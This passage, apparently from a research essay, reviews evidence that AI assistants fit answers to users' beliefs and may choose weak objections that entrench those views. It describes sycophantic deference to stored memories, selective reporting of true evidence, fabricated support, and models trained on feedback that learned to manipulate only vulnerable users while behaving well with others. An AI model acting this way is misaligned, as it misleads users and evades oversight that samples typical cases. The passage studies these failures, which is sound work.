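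The experiments do not show how often any of this happens, since they measured the effect of a single session rather than months of use. They also did not test people who trust an assistant to supply the other side. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That knowledge might put people on guard against a pushy message, but it gives them no reason to check other sources when the message is hardly pushy.

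## Whether assistants already fit their answers to the user's beliefs

The first two premises of the entrenchment argument are that an assistant can tell what a user believes and why, and that something pushes it toward objections the user will easily dismiss. Whether an everyday assistant chooses soft objections without being told to depends on these premises. Researchers have tested both indirectly, mostly by giving a model information about a user and checking whether its answers become more agreeable or closer to the user's outlook.

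### Answers with and without the user's history

Most earlier tests of sycophancy used short exchanges with no prior history. Jain and colleagues instead recruited 38 students at American colleges, who spent about two weeks sending a study chatbot the text questions they would normally have sent to an assistant. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. Each student had one continuous conversation with it, averaging 90 queries. The researchers then put new questions to several models, with and without a student's history attached.

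To measure agreement sycophancy, they adapted ten stories from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided against the poster in all ten. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and on a sample it matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

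The history was either the student's full conversation or a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the conversation. The researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalize.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
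| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in roughly 75% of its answers, up from 30%. The profile contained less about the student than the full conversation, yet it had a much larger effect in three of the five models. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize mattered more than the information. Commercial assistants build and present their memories in their own ways, so the effect in ChatGPT or the Gemini app could be larger or smaller.

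Much of this may not be tailoring. The researchers also attached machine-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks that had nothing to do with the student. Sycophantic answers still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. In the two models the researchers checked, a better understanding of a student's personality was not associated with more agreement. If a model becomes less critical of everyone after a long conversation, regardless of what it contains, deleting the model's notes about animal minds wouldn't help the meat-eater.

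The results for perspective sycophancy look more like tailoring. Jain and colleagues asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as abortion or taxes. Each student compared an answer written with their conversation attached to one written without it, and rated on a four-point scale how close each came to their own political views. Attaching the conversation made no significant difference on average.

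The effect of having the conversation depended on how well the model had worked out the student's politics. The researchers had asked each model to describe the student's political views from the conversation, and the student had rated the description's accuracy on a five-step scale. With each step up in accuracy, having the conversation brought the policy answers closer to the student's views by a further 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A model that made no guess was two steps below one rated "very accurate", a difference of about 0.4 points for Claude and a quarter of a point for GPT.

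This task is somewhat like choosing an objection, because the model had to pick one tax policy from many. If it used what it knew of the student's politics to pick a policy the student would like, it made the kind of selection that the entrenchment argument is about. But the shifts are small, and the researchers could not randomly assign how well the model understood each student. Students whose politics were easy to infer had probably talked about politics more, and may have differed in other ways too.

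Students also gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs. This doesn't show that tailoring is widespread, because language models generate text partly at random, and two answers written with no history would often have recommended different policies too. The study had no such pairs for comparison.

### How much the models knew

The students rated the descriptions of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini. In many of the remaining cases, the model declined to guess. These rates are impressive given that the conversations were mostly about coursework, cooking, travel and similar subjects. But people may accept a vague description of themselves as accurate, so the true accuracy could be lower.

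An assistant needs more than this to pick a soft objection. It could not tell from the meat-eater's conservatism, or even from their opposition to animal rights laws, whether they would dismiss the climate objection or the infants objection. It needs the meat-eater's reason for their view, which may come from the question itself or from a saved note like the one about abortion that Karadal and Keküllüoğlu obtained. But none of the studies in this section tested whether a model can predict which argument a given person would dismiss.

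Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested whether ChatGPT infers a user's outlook from their views on some subjects and applies it to others. They invented two users, one with views typical of Republican voters and one with views typical of Democratic voters, and gave ChatGPT each user's position on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs without naming a party. A third user had no stated views. They asked eight questions that did not directly concern those four topics. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers to the Republican user, while "democracy" and "global" appeared more often in answers to the Democratic user. Even when answers to the two users covered the same topic, the reasoning differed. The pattern was similar whether ChatGPT got the views from custom instructions or from memory.

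This is a small qualitative study of one model, GPT-4o, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the variation is random. It is still a useful illustration because a different emphasis on the economy is what one would expect if the assistant were choosing considerations to suit the user. The two most similar sets of answers were those given to the Democratic user with custom instructions and to the user with no stated views. An assistant's default answers may already suit some users so well that tailoring would hardly change them.

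### Stored beliefs and neutral questions

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants defer to notes about a user's beliefs when answering questions that should get the same answer whoever asks. Each of its 200 test cases on sycophancy pairs a neutral question with a list of notes, typically about ten, on an invented user. Some of the notes record a relevant belief, a self-image or a claim to expertise. Eighteen models answered the questions, and another model graded how far each answer deferred to the notes.

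The median failure rate was 97%. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed in every case, Claude Opus 4.5 in 87.5%, and GPT-5.2, which did best, in 59%. When the researchers turned the notes off, failures fell substantially.

These figures say little about how often assistants defer to users in ordinary conversation. The researchers built their cases with the same kind of tree search that Hadoux and colleagues used to choose arguments, and it favored combinations of notes and questions that tripped up a few test models. Human reviewers then removed only cases that seemed unnatural or missed the point. Each model also answered three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. On a single answer, GPT-5.2 failed in 36% of cases. If it had been equally likely to fail in every case, three attempts would have produced a failure rate of

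1 − (1 − 0.36)³ ≈ 74%.

The actual rate was 59%, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases. Counting three answers makes little difference for Grok 4, which failed 99% of the time on the first answer. Grading is another source of error, since the automatic grader and a human agreed in only 78% of the 50 cases they both checked on whether an answer failed.

PersistBench gives stronger evidence that models can be made to defer to stored beliefs than of how often they do. This deference matters for objections because users form their views partly from answers to neutral questions. Suppose the assistant has a note that the meat-eater believes animals lack complex thought, and the meat-eater asks what scientists know about pigs' minds. If the note biases the answer toward that belief, the meat-eater will see weaker evidence against it. When they later ask for the other side, an objection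 based on pigs' abilities will have to overcome the assistant's earlier answer.

### A chatbot told to disagree

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, instructed GPT-4o to argue against people's opinions and measured how much each side's position changed. They recruited 266 American adults and assigned each one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement opposing their view. Others debated a chatbot for at least ten minutes, either a standard one or a personalized one that had their demographic details, a short self-description, their opinion and their written reasons for it. Afterward, the researchers gave the model the transcript and asked it to rate its own agreement with the topic.

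On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot moved by 1.19 points on average and the personalized one by 1.48. Counting movement in either direction, the people debating them moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points, not significantly more than the 0.75 points among people who had only read a statement. The chatbots mostly ended up closer to neutral rather than changing sides, and the average distance between person and chatbot fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7.

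The study's design made the chatbot likely to appear to give in to its user, because it started near the opposite end of the scale from the person and almost any change in its position would bring it closer. The apparent effect of personalization is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts the difference between the two chatbots at about 0.29 points, which is 1.7 times its standard error and short of the usual threshold for significance.

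The chatbot may also have been yielding to arguments, whoever made them. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, asked four older models for their position on 62 political statements, with and without an added argument. The prompt did not present the argument as the user's own view, yet the positions generally shifted toward it. DeepSeek-R1's average position, on a scale from −2 to 2, fell from 0.39 to −0.53 when the prompt included an argument against each statement, though arguments in favor barely changed it. It is reasonable to change position after a good argument, and neither Kaur nor Jiang and colleagues established how much of the change was justified.

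Assistants sometimes fit their answers to the user's beliefs in ways that look generous. One participant defended compulsory community service in schools by describing how a requirement had led them to love volunteering. The chatbot, which was supposed to argue against compulsory service, replied that the story showed how a requirement can inspire people. It could have pointed out that we can learn little from one enthusiastic volunteer about the students who resented the requirement.

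Objections can therefore get weaker even if the assistant chooses well at the start. Suppose it gives the meat-eater the infants objection, and the user replies that infants will think one day. The assistant could test the view further by bringing up an adult who has permanently lost the capacity for complex thought. If it instead called the reply a fair point and moved on to the climate, the user would think they had answered the best objection available. Participants in the experiment noticed the chatbot moving toward their views, but they perceived much less movement than the researchers measured, and they rated the personalized chatbot as no more sycophantic than the standard one.

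### From users' approval to soft objections

When developers train a language model on people's ratings, they commonly use a reward model to predict the ratings and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. If people tend to rate agreeable answers higher, the language model will become more agreeable, even if the developers didn't intend it.

People seem to give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them. In *Bytes of a Feather*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a topic such as animal research with a chatbot based on GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's position. Participants found it more competent, trustworthy and satisfying when it shared their opinion, although the correlations were modest, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. They also thought it was more persuasive when it agreed with them,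 but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore reward the chatbot that changed people's opinions less.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots, which they saw as unbiased, to ones that challenged their views. Short conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made them more certain. The researchers attributed people's enjoyment to validation, and the change in attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts. This need not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people disliked extra sycophancy, because Rathje and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disagreeable one rather than with one that already leaned toward the user.

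A general taste for agreement would make an assistant softer on everybody. To explain why it might give different objections to different users, we need to bring in the user model. Suppose half of the people who ask for the case against eating meat think it is permissible because animals lack complex thought, and the other half because it harms no other human being. Suppose also that people give an answer 8 out of 10 if it contains a serious objection that misses their reason, and 6 out of 10 if the objection challenges it. (The numbers are invented.)

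If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the infants objection and the climate objection will each get an 8 from half the users and a 6 from the rest. Both average 7, so training on these ratings would not favor either one. If the model knows each user's reason, it can give the climate objection to the first group and the infants objection to the second, and get an 8 every time. Training would then reward it for choosing objections that miss the user's reason, though nobody would have told it to do this. A developer who looked only at the average rating would see an improvement.

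The same training would have the opposite effect if the ratings were reversed. People who ask for objections may give an 8 to the one that makes them think and a 6 to the one that misses, and then the user model would make the assistant better at challenging them. The outcome depends on how people rate objections they have asked for. Eder and colleagues did not measure this, since their participants discussed a topic with a chatbot without asking it to disagree. The ratings also have to come from people whose views are at stake. Hired raters with no opinion about meat have no reason of their own to protect, though they might still prefer answers that treat the user gently.

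Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A check on typical users could therefore miss the problem. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat people differently because doing so earns better feedback. However, manipulation is much worse than choosing a comfortable objection, and simulated users may be easier to tell apart than real ones.

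Training on approval is only one possible explanation for what Jain and colleagues found. Their memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, and a model might treat that as a request to side with the user, even if it was never rewarded for giving that person soft answers. They say more work is needed to separate the effects of instructions, memories and training.

### Models that hold steady, and good reasons to adapt

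The results differ too much between models for deference to be an unavoidable effect of memory. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in agreement with either form of history, and GPT-5.2 did much better in PersistBench than most other models. Gemini 3 Pro, from about the same time, failed every case, so it's unclear whether developers are fixing the problem. GPT 5.1 also excused the user in 41% of its answers with no history, so the lack of change doesn't mean it was free of sycophancy. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, and the successors released since then may behave better or worse.

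A model can also avoid deferring to a user's beliefs by ignoring what it knows about the user. PersistBench includes 100 cases in which a good answer requires the notes. GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of them in 23% of these cases, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5, which deferred to users' beliefs much more often. The meat-eater needs a model that both uses helpful notes well and resists sycophancy. This should be possible in principle, since Pulipaka and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two across all 18 models.

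Different answers for different users are often justified. If the user told the assistant last week that they already know the climate figures, it is sensible to leave them out this time. If the notes record that the user recently lost a baby, avoiding the infants objection would be ordinary tact, although someone who saw only the list of objections might conclude that the assistant was protecting the user's opinion. The assistant could still challenge the view tactfully by using the example of the adult. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that mirroring the user's perspective can help when someone wants personal advice but is less appropriate in a discussion of politics.

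A difference between the answers two users get counts as sycophancy, then, only if it makes the answers worse in some way. The advice study has a rough standard for this, because a forum had judged that the user was in the wrong. PersistBench also has a standard, because its questions were meant to have answers that don't depend on the user. The study of political explanations doesn't, because a conservative student who got a conservative policy still got an accurate answer.

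### Nobody has yet measured the objections

None of these studies compared the objections an assistant chose for different users who asked for the case against their view. Jiang and colleagues came closest, because their chatbot argued against each participant and, in one group, had the participant's written reasons. They checked that its opening arguments opposed the participant, but not how strong those arguments were. They also did not check whether the personalized chatbot avoided the participant's reasons more often than the standard one did, as we would expect if the entrenchment argument were right.

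The evidence about agreement and framing may not apply to requests for objections, because asking for objections changes what pleases the user. The agreeable answer to "Was I wrong?" is no. But if someone asks for the strongest case against their view, an agreeable assistant might argue hard, as asked, or it might write something that looks like a strong case but leaves the user comfortable. A model that was very sycophantic in the advice study could do either.

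The second response is more likely if the habits that Jain and colleagues observed persist after such a request. They found that models with an accurate picture of a student's politics chose policies slightly closer to the student's views without being asked to. A similar effect on the choice of objections would lead an assistant to give the meat-eater the climate objection a little more often than chance or quality would justify. The measured effect was at most about 0.4 points on a four-point scale, so a similar one would probably not decide the choice every time. The advice results allow for a much stronger effect, but they concern how often a model says that the user did nothing wrong, and an assistant can disagree openly while choosing a soft objection.

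## Whether a careful user can correct for the selection

The last premise of the entrenchment argument is that users can't detect a soft choice of objections, or can't correct for it. The user who knew that the assistant would offer "Meat is murder" in any case learned nothing from it and stayed at 80%. But that user knew exactly how the assistant chose. Most people know at best that an assistant might be trying to please them, so they have much less information to use in correcting for its choice.

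### What a weak objection is evidence of

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a user who is 50% confident that pigs can't plan ahead asks an assistant for evidence that they can. An objection is strong if the user can find no good answer to it, and weak otherwise. Each objection has a 60% chance of being strong if the user's view is false, and a 40% chance if it is true. A strong objection is therefore modest evidence that the view is false, and a weak one is modest evidence that it is true.

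The assistant finds two objections each time and shows a weak one whenever it has one, so the user sees a strong objection only when both are strong. If the view is false, each objection has a 0.6 chance of being strong, and the chance that both are is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The user therefore sees a weak objection 64% of the time, compared with 40% if the assistant picked at random. If the assistant has five objections to choose from, the user sees a weak one 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of the time.

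A user updates on a weak objection by multiplying the odds that the view is true by how many times likelier that objection is if the view is true than if it is false. If the user assumes the objection was picked at random, this factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and three weak objections in a row raise the user's confidence in the view from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%.

A user who knows the assistant's rule raises the odds of the view by less after seeing a weak objection. A weak objection appears 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time if the view is true and 64% of the time if it is false, so the right multiplier is 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31. After a strong objection, this user cuts the odds to 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44 of what they were, because the assistant gives a strong objection only when it has no weak one. A user who assumes a random pick cuts them less, to about 0.67 of what they were.

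The table gives each user's average confidence after one objection, when the view is in fact false and both users started at 50%.

| Objections the assistant chooses from | User who assumes a random pick | User who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 49.9% |

Once the assistant has a choice of objections, the first user moves in the wrong direction on average. The second user, who understands perfectly how the assistant chooses, always moves in the right direction, and learns slightly more from an assistant that picks the weaker of two objections than from one that picks at random. But when the assistant has ten objections to choose from, it almost never presents a strong one, so even the second user learns almost nothing from it. In this example, knowing the selection rule keeps a user's belief from hardening, but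 the belief may still barely change.

A user between these two knows that the assistant favors weak objections but not how many it chooses from. If this user assumes two when the real number is five, their average confidence in the false view rises to 54.7%. Overestimating the number also causes errors, since a user whose view is true drops to about 45% confidence if they assume five when the real number is two. To correct for selection, users need to know roughly how strong it is as well as that it happens.

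### A factual sycophant and a rational user

The illustration borrows its probabilities from the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a user and an assistant discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current beliefs. Someone who is 70% confident that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
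2. The assistant privately draws two pieces of evidence, which can be thought of as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
3. The assistant reports one piece of evidence to the user.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

An impartial assistant reports one of the two at random. A factual sycophant reports the one that best supports what the user has just said. In symbols, it chooses the true report *ρ* that maximizes

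p(*H* = *H*\* | *ρ*),

where *H* is the correct answer, *H*\* is the answer the user has just given, and p is the probability that the user would assign after hearing the report. A third kind of assistant follows the same rule but can also make evidence up. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the assistant was sycophantic, from never to always in steps of one-tenth, and had it behave impartially the rest of the time.

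Every simulated user started at 50% confidence. For each level of sycophancy, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became at least 99% confident in the false answer. They call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

The first set of users assumed that the assistant was impartial. When it always fabricated support, half of them spiraled, because nothing it told them depended on the truth and it could push their beliefs in either direction. The factual sycophant misled fewer users, but still significantly more than an impartial assistant did, even when it was sycophantic in only one round out of ten.

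At a multiplier of 1.5, a user who starts at 50% needs twelve more supporting replies than opposing ones to reach 99%. If each weak objection had the same effect as a supporting reply, a user who gets three or four objections per answer would need at least three or four answers containing only weak ones. One such answer could noticeably raise a trusting user's confidence, but it wouldn't take them from 50% to near-certainty.

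The second set of users knew how a sycophant picks its evidence but not how often this assistant was sycophantic. They began by treating every rate as equally likely, and revised that estimate along with their answer to the main question. Far fewer of them spiraled than in the first set, but selected truths misled them more than fabrications did. With the fabricating assistant, they did significantly worse than with an impartial one only when it was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 50%, they quickly noticed and stopped trusting it. With the factual sycophant, they did significantly worse at every rate from 20% up.

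Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them, and the probabilities support this. An assistant that can invent evidence can support the user every time, which soon looks suspicious. One limited to the truth can support a false opinion only when at least one of its two facts does, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial assistant would support it 40% of the time anyway, and a user would need many replies to tell the two rates apart.

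The danger to informed users is limited, however. When someone reasons correctly from a correct account of how their evidence arises, beliefs they hold with 99% confidence must be right about 99% of the time. So informed users who start at 50% can spiral in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases in spiraling are sometimes small, but argue that even a very slight increase can be dangerous when an assistant has a huge number of users.

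The more typical outcome matters at least as much to someone who wants to hear objections. When the assistant was highly sycophantic, informed users tended to realize this, discount what it told them, and stay near 50%. They avoided false certainty but learned little about the question. Similarly, a user who has rightly stopped trusting an assistant's objections will keep their existing view, this time because of their own caution.

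### Why nobody learns on average

Batista and Griffiths use a different formal model to show how a trusting user can grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. After seeing some initial data, the user gives each possible hypothesis a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and tells the assistant which one they picked. A fair assistant would ignore this choice and draw the next example from the world. With enough examples, the user would settle on the true hypothesis, provided it was among those they were considering.

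The sycophantic assistant instead draws an example, *d*₁, of the kind one would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were true. The user takes it for a fair example and updates. Averaged over all the hypotheses the user might have named and all the examples that might have followed, the result is

E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀).

The user's average belief in a hypothesis after the new example equals their belief before it, because the assistant's examples follow the user's own guesses and so, on average, look exactly as the user expected.

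Individual users' beliefs still change. If 100 people each give the true hypothesis a 20% chance, about 20 of them will name it and the other 80 will name something else. If each person keeps to the hypothesis they named, and each hypothesis predicts different examples, then after a long conversation about 20 people are nearly certain of the truth and 80 are nearly certain of something false. The group knows no more than it did at the start, when everyone knew they were unsure.

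### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence in the next round.

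The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule, so neither chatbot had to give false information.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, regardless of the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
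| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

(A fifth chatbot, which praised participants enthusiastically but had no instruction about sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%.)

Most people in the random group failed too, but their confidence had fallen sharply, so many of them presumably knew they were failing. People who used the default chatbot failed more often and became slightly more confident. The evidence for some of the other differences is weaker. The gap in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could easily be chance, and the gap between the default and disconfirming ones is barely significant on a one-sided test.

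Uneven dropout may also make the random group's results look better than they should. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of that group but only 1.8% of the confirming group, and the people who gave up may have been those who were stuck. But even if 16.1% of the random group's final guesses were also missing, and none of those people would have found the rule, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the rate with the default chatbot.

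Batista and Griffiths suggest explanations for the default chatbot's behavior other than a tendency to please users. It may have treated a stated guess as a request for verification, or favored examples that kept the conversation coherent. The effect on the user would be the same.

The random sequences did better than the disconfirming ones, which is a reason to doubt that objections work best when they target what a person has just said. The sequence 2-8-14 disproves "increases by 2", but it is consistent with "even numbers that go up" and "even numbers in equal steps". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 would rule out all three. Likewise, an objection that answers one stated reason can leave a related mistake uncorrected. The comparison with political or moral views is loose, though, because participants had not held their theories about number sequences for years.

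### People who know the evidence was selected

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can correct for selection they know about, using 414 students in New York. Batista and Griffiths did not set out to test this. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D, but 45% of the balls in the red urn were A's, compared with 10% in the yellow. One student, the sender, saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to another student, the receiver. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this estimate was, and receivers earned more for being accurate.

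Receivers knew how many balls the sender had and how many the sender could show. When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance that the urn was red at 82% on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a random ball. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they put it at 64%, which shows they understood that a selected A is weaker evidence. But 50 balls from the yellow urn have a 99.5% chance of including at least one A, so if every sender had shown the best ball available, the right answer would have been almost exactly 50%.

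A minority of senders avoided showing A's when the urn was yellow, although it cost them money, so an A still carried some information. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers with an ideal receiver who knew how senders actually behaved. By that standard, receivers' answers were about 5 to 12 points too high when senders could select. Judging by the difference between 50 balls and no selection, receivers made roughly two-thirds of the correction they needed.

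A difference of a few points can understate how much accuracy receivers lose. In the condition where senders showed up to three balls out of 50, an ideal receiver's answers would have had a correlation of 0.39 with the urn's color. Real receivers' answers had a correlation of 0.15.

In theory, selection can make evidence more useful to someone who understands it. Farina and colleagues predicted that an ideal receiver would learn more from three balls picked out of ten than from three unselected balls, because a sender who shows a poor ball despite having ten to choose from reveals a lot. The same thing happened in the illustration when the assistant had two objections to choose from. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that whether anticipated selection helps or hurts depends on how the noise in the evidence is distributed. But the benefit goes to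 people who fully correct for the selection, and receivers in the experiment did not significantly gain from selection.

People may also differ widely around the average correction of two-thirds. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Benjamin Enke in which most people either ignored selection or fully corrected for it. Farina and colleagues likewise find that a mixture of sophisticated receivers and naive ones, who take evidence at face value, would explain the errors they saw. If assistants' users divide in the same way, some need no help, while others would harden in their beliefs about as much as the trusting user in the illustration.

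These students were also in an unusually good position to correct for the selection. They knew which way the sender was trying to sway them. After each of the 30 rounds, they also saw every ball the sender could have shown, which is feedback that an assistant's users don't get.

*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a related experiment in which senders could disclose one or two attributes of something. Senders expected that disclosing only one attribute would make receivers more suspicious about the other, but it did not. Similarly, the meat-eater who gets a full and accurate answer about the climate may not wonder why it leaves out animal minds.

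### When the correction is unwelcome

Unlike the color of an urn, the strength of the case against one's own view often matters to people. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested whether people read selective evidence differently when they care about the answer. Receivers, mostly students in Berlin, had to guess a number from 1 to 5. The number was meaningless for some receivers, while for others it was their rank on an intelligence test they had just taken, with 1 the best. A sender who knew the number had to tell the truth but could be vague, for instance by saying it was "1, 2 or 3".

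Suppose the sender earns more the closer the receiver's guess is to 1. The sender would prove that the number was 1, or at least rule out 3, if they could, so a skeptical receiver who is told "1, 2 or 3" guesses 3. Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the skeptical guess. Receivers scored about 0.11 lower when the skeptical guess meant a worse test result than when the number had no meaning. When the researchers reversed the sender's incentive, so that the skeptical guess meant a better result, receivers were not significantly more skeptical than with a meaningless number.

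To correct for soft objections, a user has to accept that the other side's case is stronger than it looked, which is an unwelcome conclusion. In the published version, Hagenbach and Saucet offer two explanations. People may work out the skeptical reading and then push it aside, or they may reason about the evidence in steps and stop sooner when they dislike where the reasoning is leading. Users would find the second hard to notice in themselves. They might decide that an objection was weak and stop before considering that the assistant may have had better ones.

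Motivated reasoning therefore makes the premise about correction more plausible than the rational models do. However, the effect in this experiment was moderate and reduced people's skepticism without eliminating it. The participants also had no political or moral views at stake.

### Knowing that selection happens without knowing the rule

The informed users in the simulations and the students with the urns knew how the evidence could have been selected. An assistant's users are uncertain about the selection rule, because they don't know how many objections the assistant considered, whether it favored kindness or thoroughness, or which of their remarks influenced it.

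A user may not be able to tell from an answer whether its objections were chosen to suit them. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyzes a receiver who can't verify whether a sender left data out, or how much data the sender had. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim something better than the truth and supply evidence that looks as it would if the claim were true. An assistant may not plan this way, but training on approval could reward similar answers. A user who believes their view is well supported would expect a fair list to contain one or two respectable objections and a couple of poor ones, so they would have no reason to suspect an assistant that produced such a list.

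A user who knows that an assistant is sycophantic can still misjudge what triggers it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that models revise their answers in response to claims attributed to outside sources as well as the user's own claims, and that they defer to the user even when no approval is at stake. (They use "factual sycophancy" for deference to a user's false beliefs, which is different from the factual sycophant in the simulations.) They propose that models generally adjust to information supplied in a conversation and give the user's assertions too much weight. If so, a meat-eater who carefully hides their opinion but pastes in an article defending it might still get objections that favor the article's view.

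Telling people about sycophancy may do little to reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings changed how users saw the AI but did not make them less susceptible to its advice.

### Where real users differ from the models

In both formal models, the user learns everything through one assistant. Real users usually have other sources, some of which will lean the other way. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) analyzes a jury that wrongly treats the evidence each side selects as if it were random. When both litigants produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, because the two selections offset each other. People can thus be protected without understanding selection. The danger is therefore smaller than the models imply, at least for users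 who regularly hear from committed opponents of their view.

The models also leave out users' own knowledge. That knowledge should make real people harder to mislead, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, in which sycophantic replies shifted people's judgments of interpersonal conflicts, including their own, which they presumably knew more about than the AI did. Users may also bring what they learn elsewhere back to the assistant. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's beliefs. Those logs cover extreme cases, so they don't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

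The simulations also assume that users know exactly how much each piece of evidence should move them. Real users have to judge the strength of an objection themselves, and disconfirmation bias, the tendency to examine opposing arguments harder, can distort that judgment. If the user with the false belief about pigs mistakes one strong objection in four for a weak one, 55% of the assistant's objections will seem weak even when it picks at random, up from 40% without the user's error. If it picks the weaker of two, 73% will. The user's bias adds to the assistant's, so a user who corrected perfectly for the assistant's selection would still have to correct for their own bias.

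A user can examine the content of a real objection, whereas a report in the simulations is only a 0 or a 1, so the user there can learn about selection only from the pattern over many rounds. The meat-eater can read a single answer about the climate and notice that it doesn't mention animal minds. They can see that their reason has gone unanswered without knowing why the assistant left the subject out or how many objections it considered. This check is better at catching objections that miss the user's reason than weak objections to it, which can look like the best available.

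Finally, the simulated users only listen, while real ones can think of objections themselves. A user who already knows the infants objection and doesn't find it in the answer has some evidence about how the assistant chooses objections. But people don't readily look for evidence against their own ideas. Batista and Griffiths didn't let participants test their own sequences, but in Wason's original task people could, and they overwhelmingly proposed sequences that fitted their current guess. Someone who thought the rule was "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12, and hardly ever something like 3-2-1. Users' ability to notice that the assistant has left out the best objection depends largely on how much they already know about the subject, and people often turn to an assistant because they know little.

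## Whether the findings hold for philosophical arguments

Expertise is less help in spotting a missing objection in philosophy than in other subjects, because experts in philosophy disagree about which objection is best. Most of the experiments described so far concerned political opinions, conspiracy theories or puzzles. The meat-eater's question differs from these, as do many of the questions researchers ask to test an idea.

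In an invented example, an AI researcher believes that a language model cannot deceive anyone. Her argument has three premises: deceiving people means intentionally giving them a false belief, intending something requires beliefs and desires, and language models have neither. She asks an assistant for the best objections.

### What is different about a philosophical question

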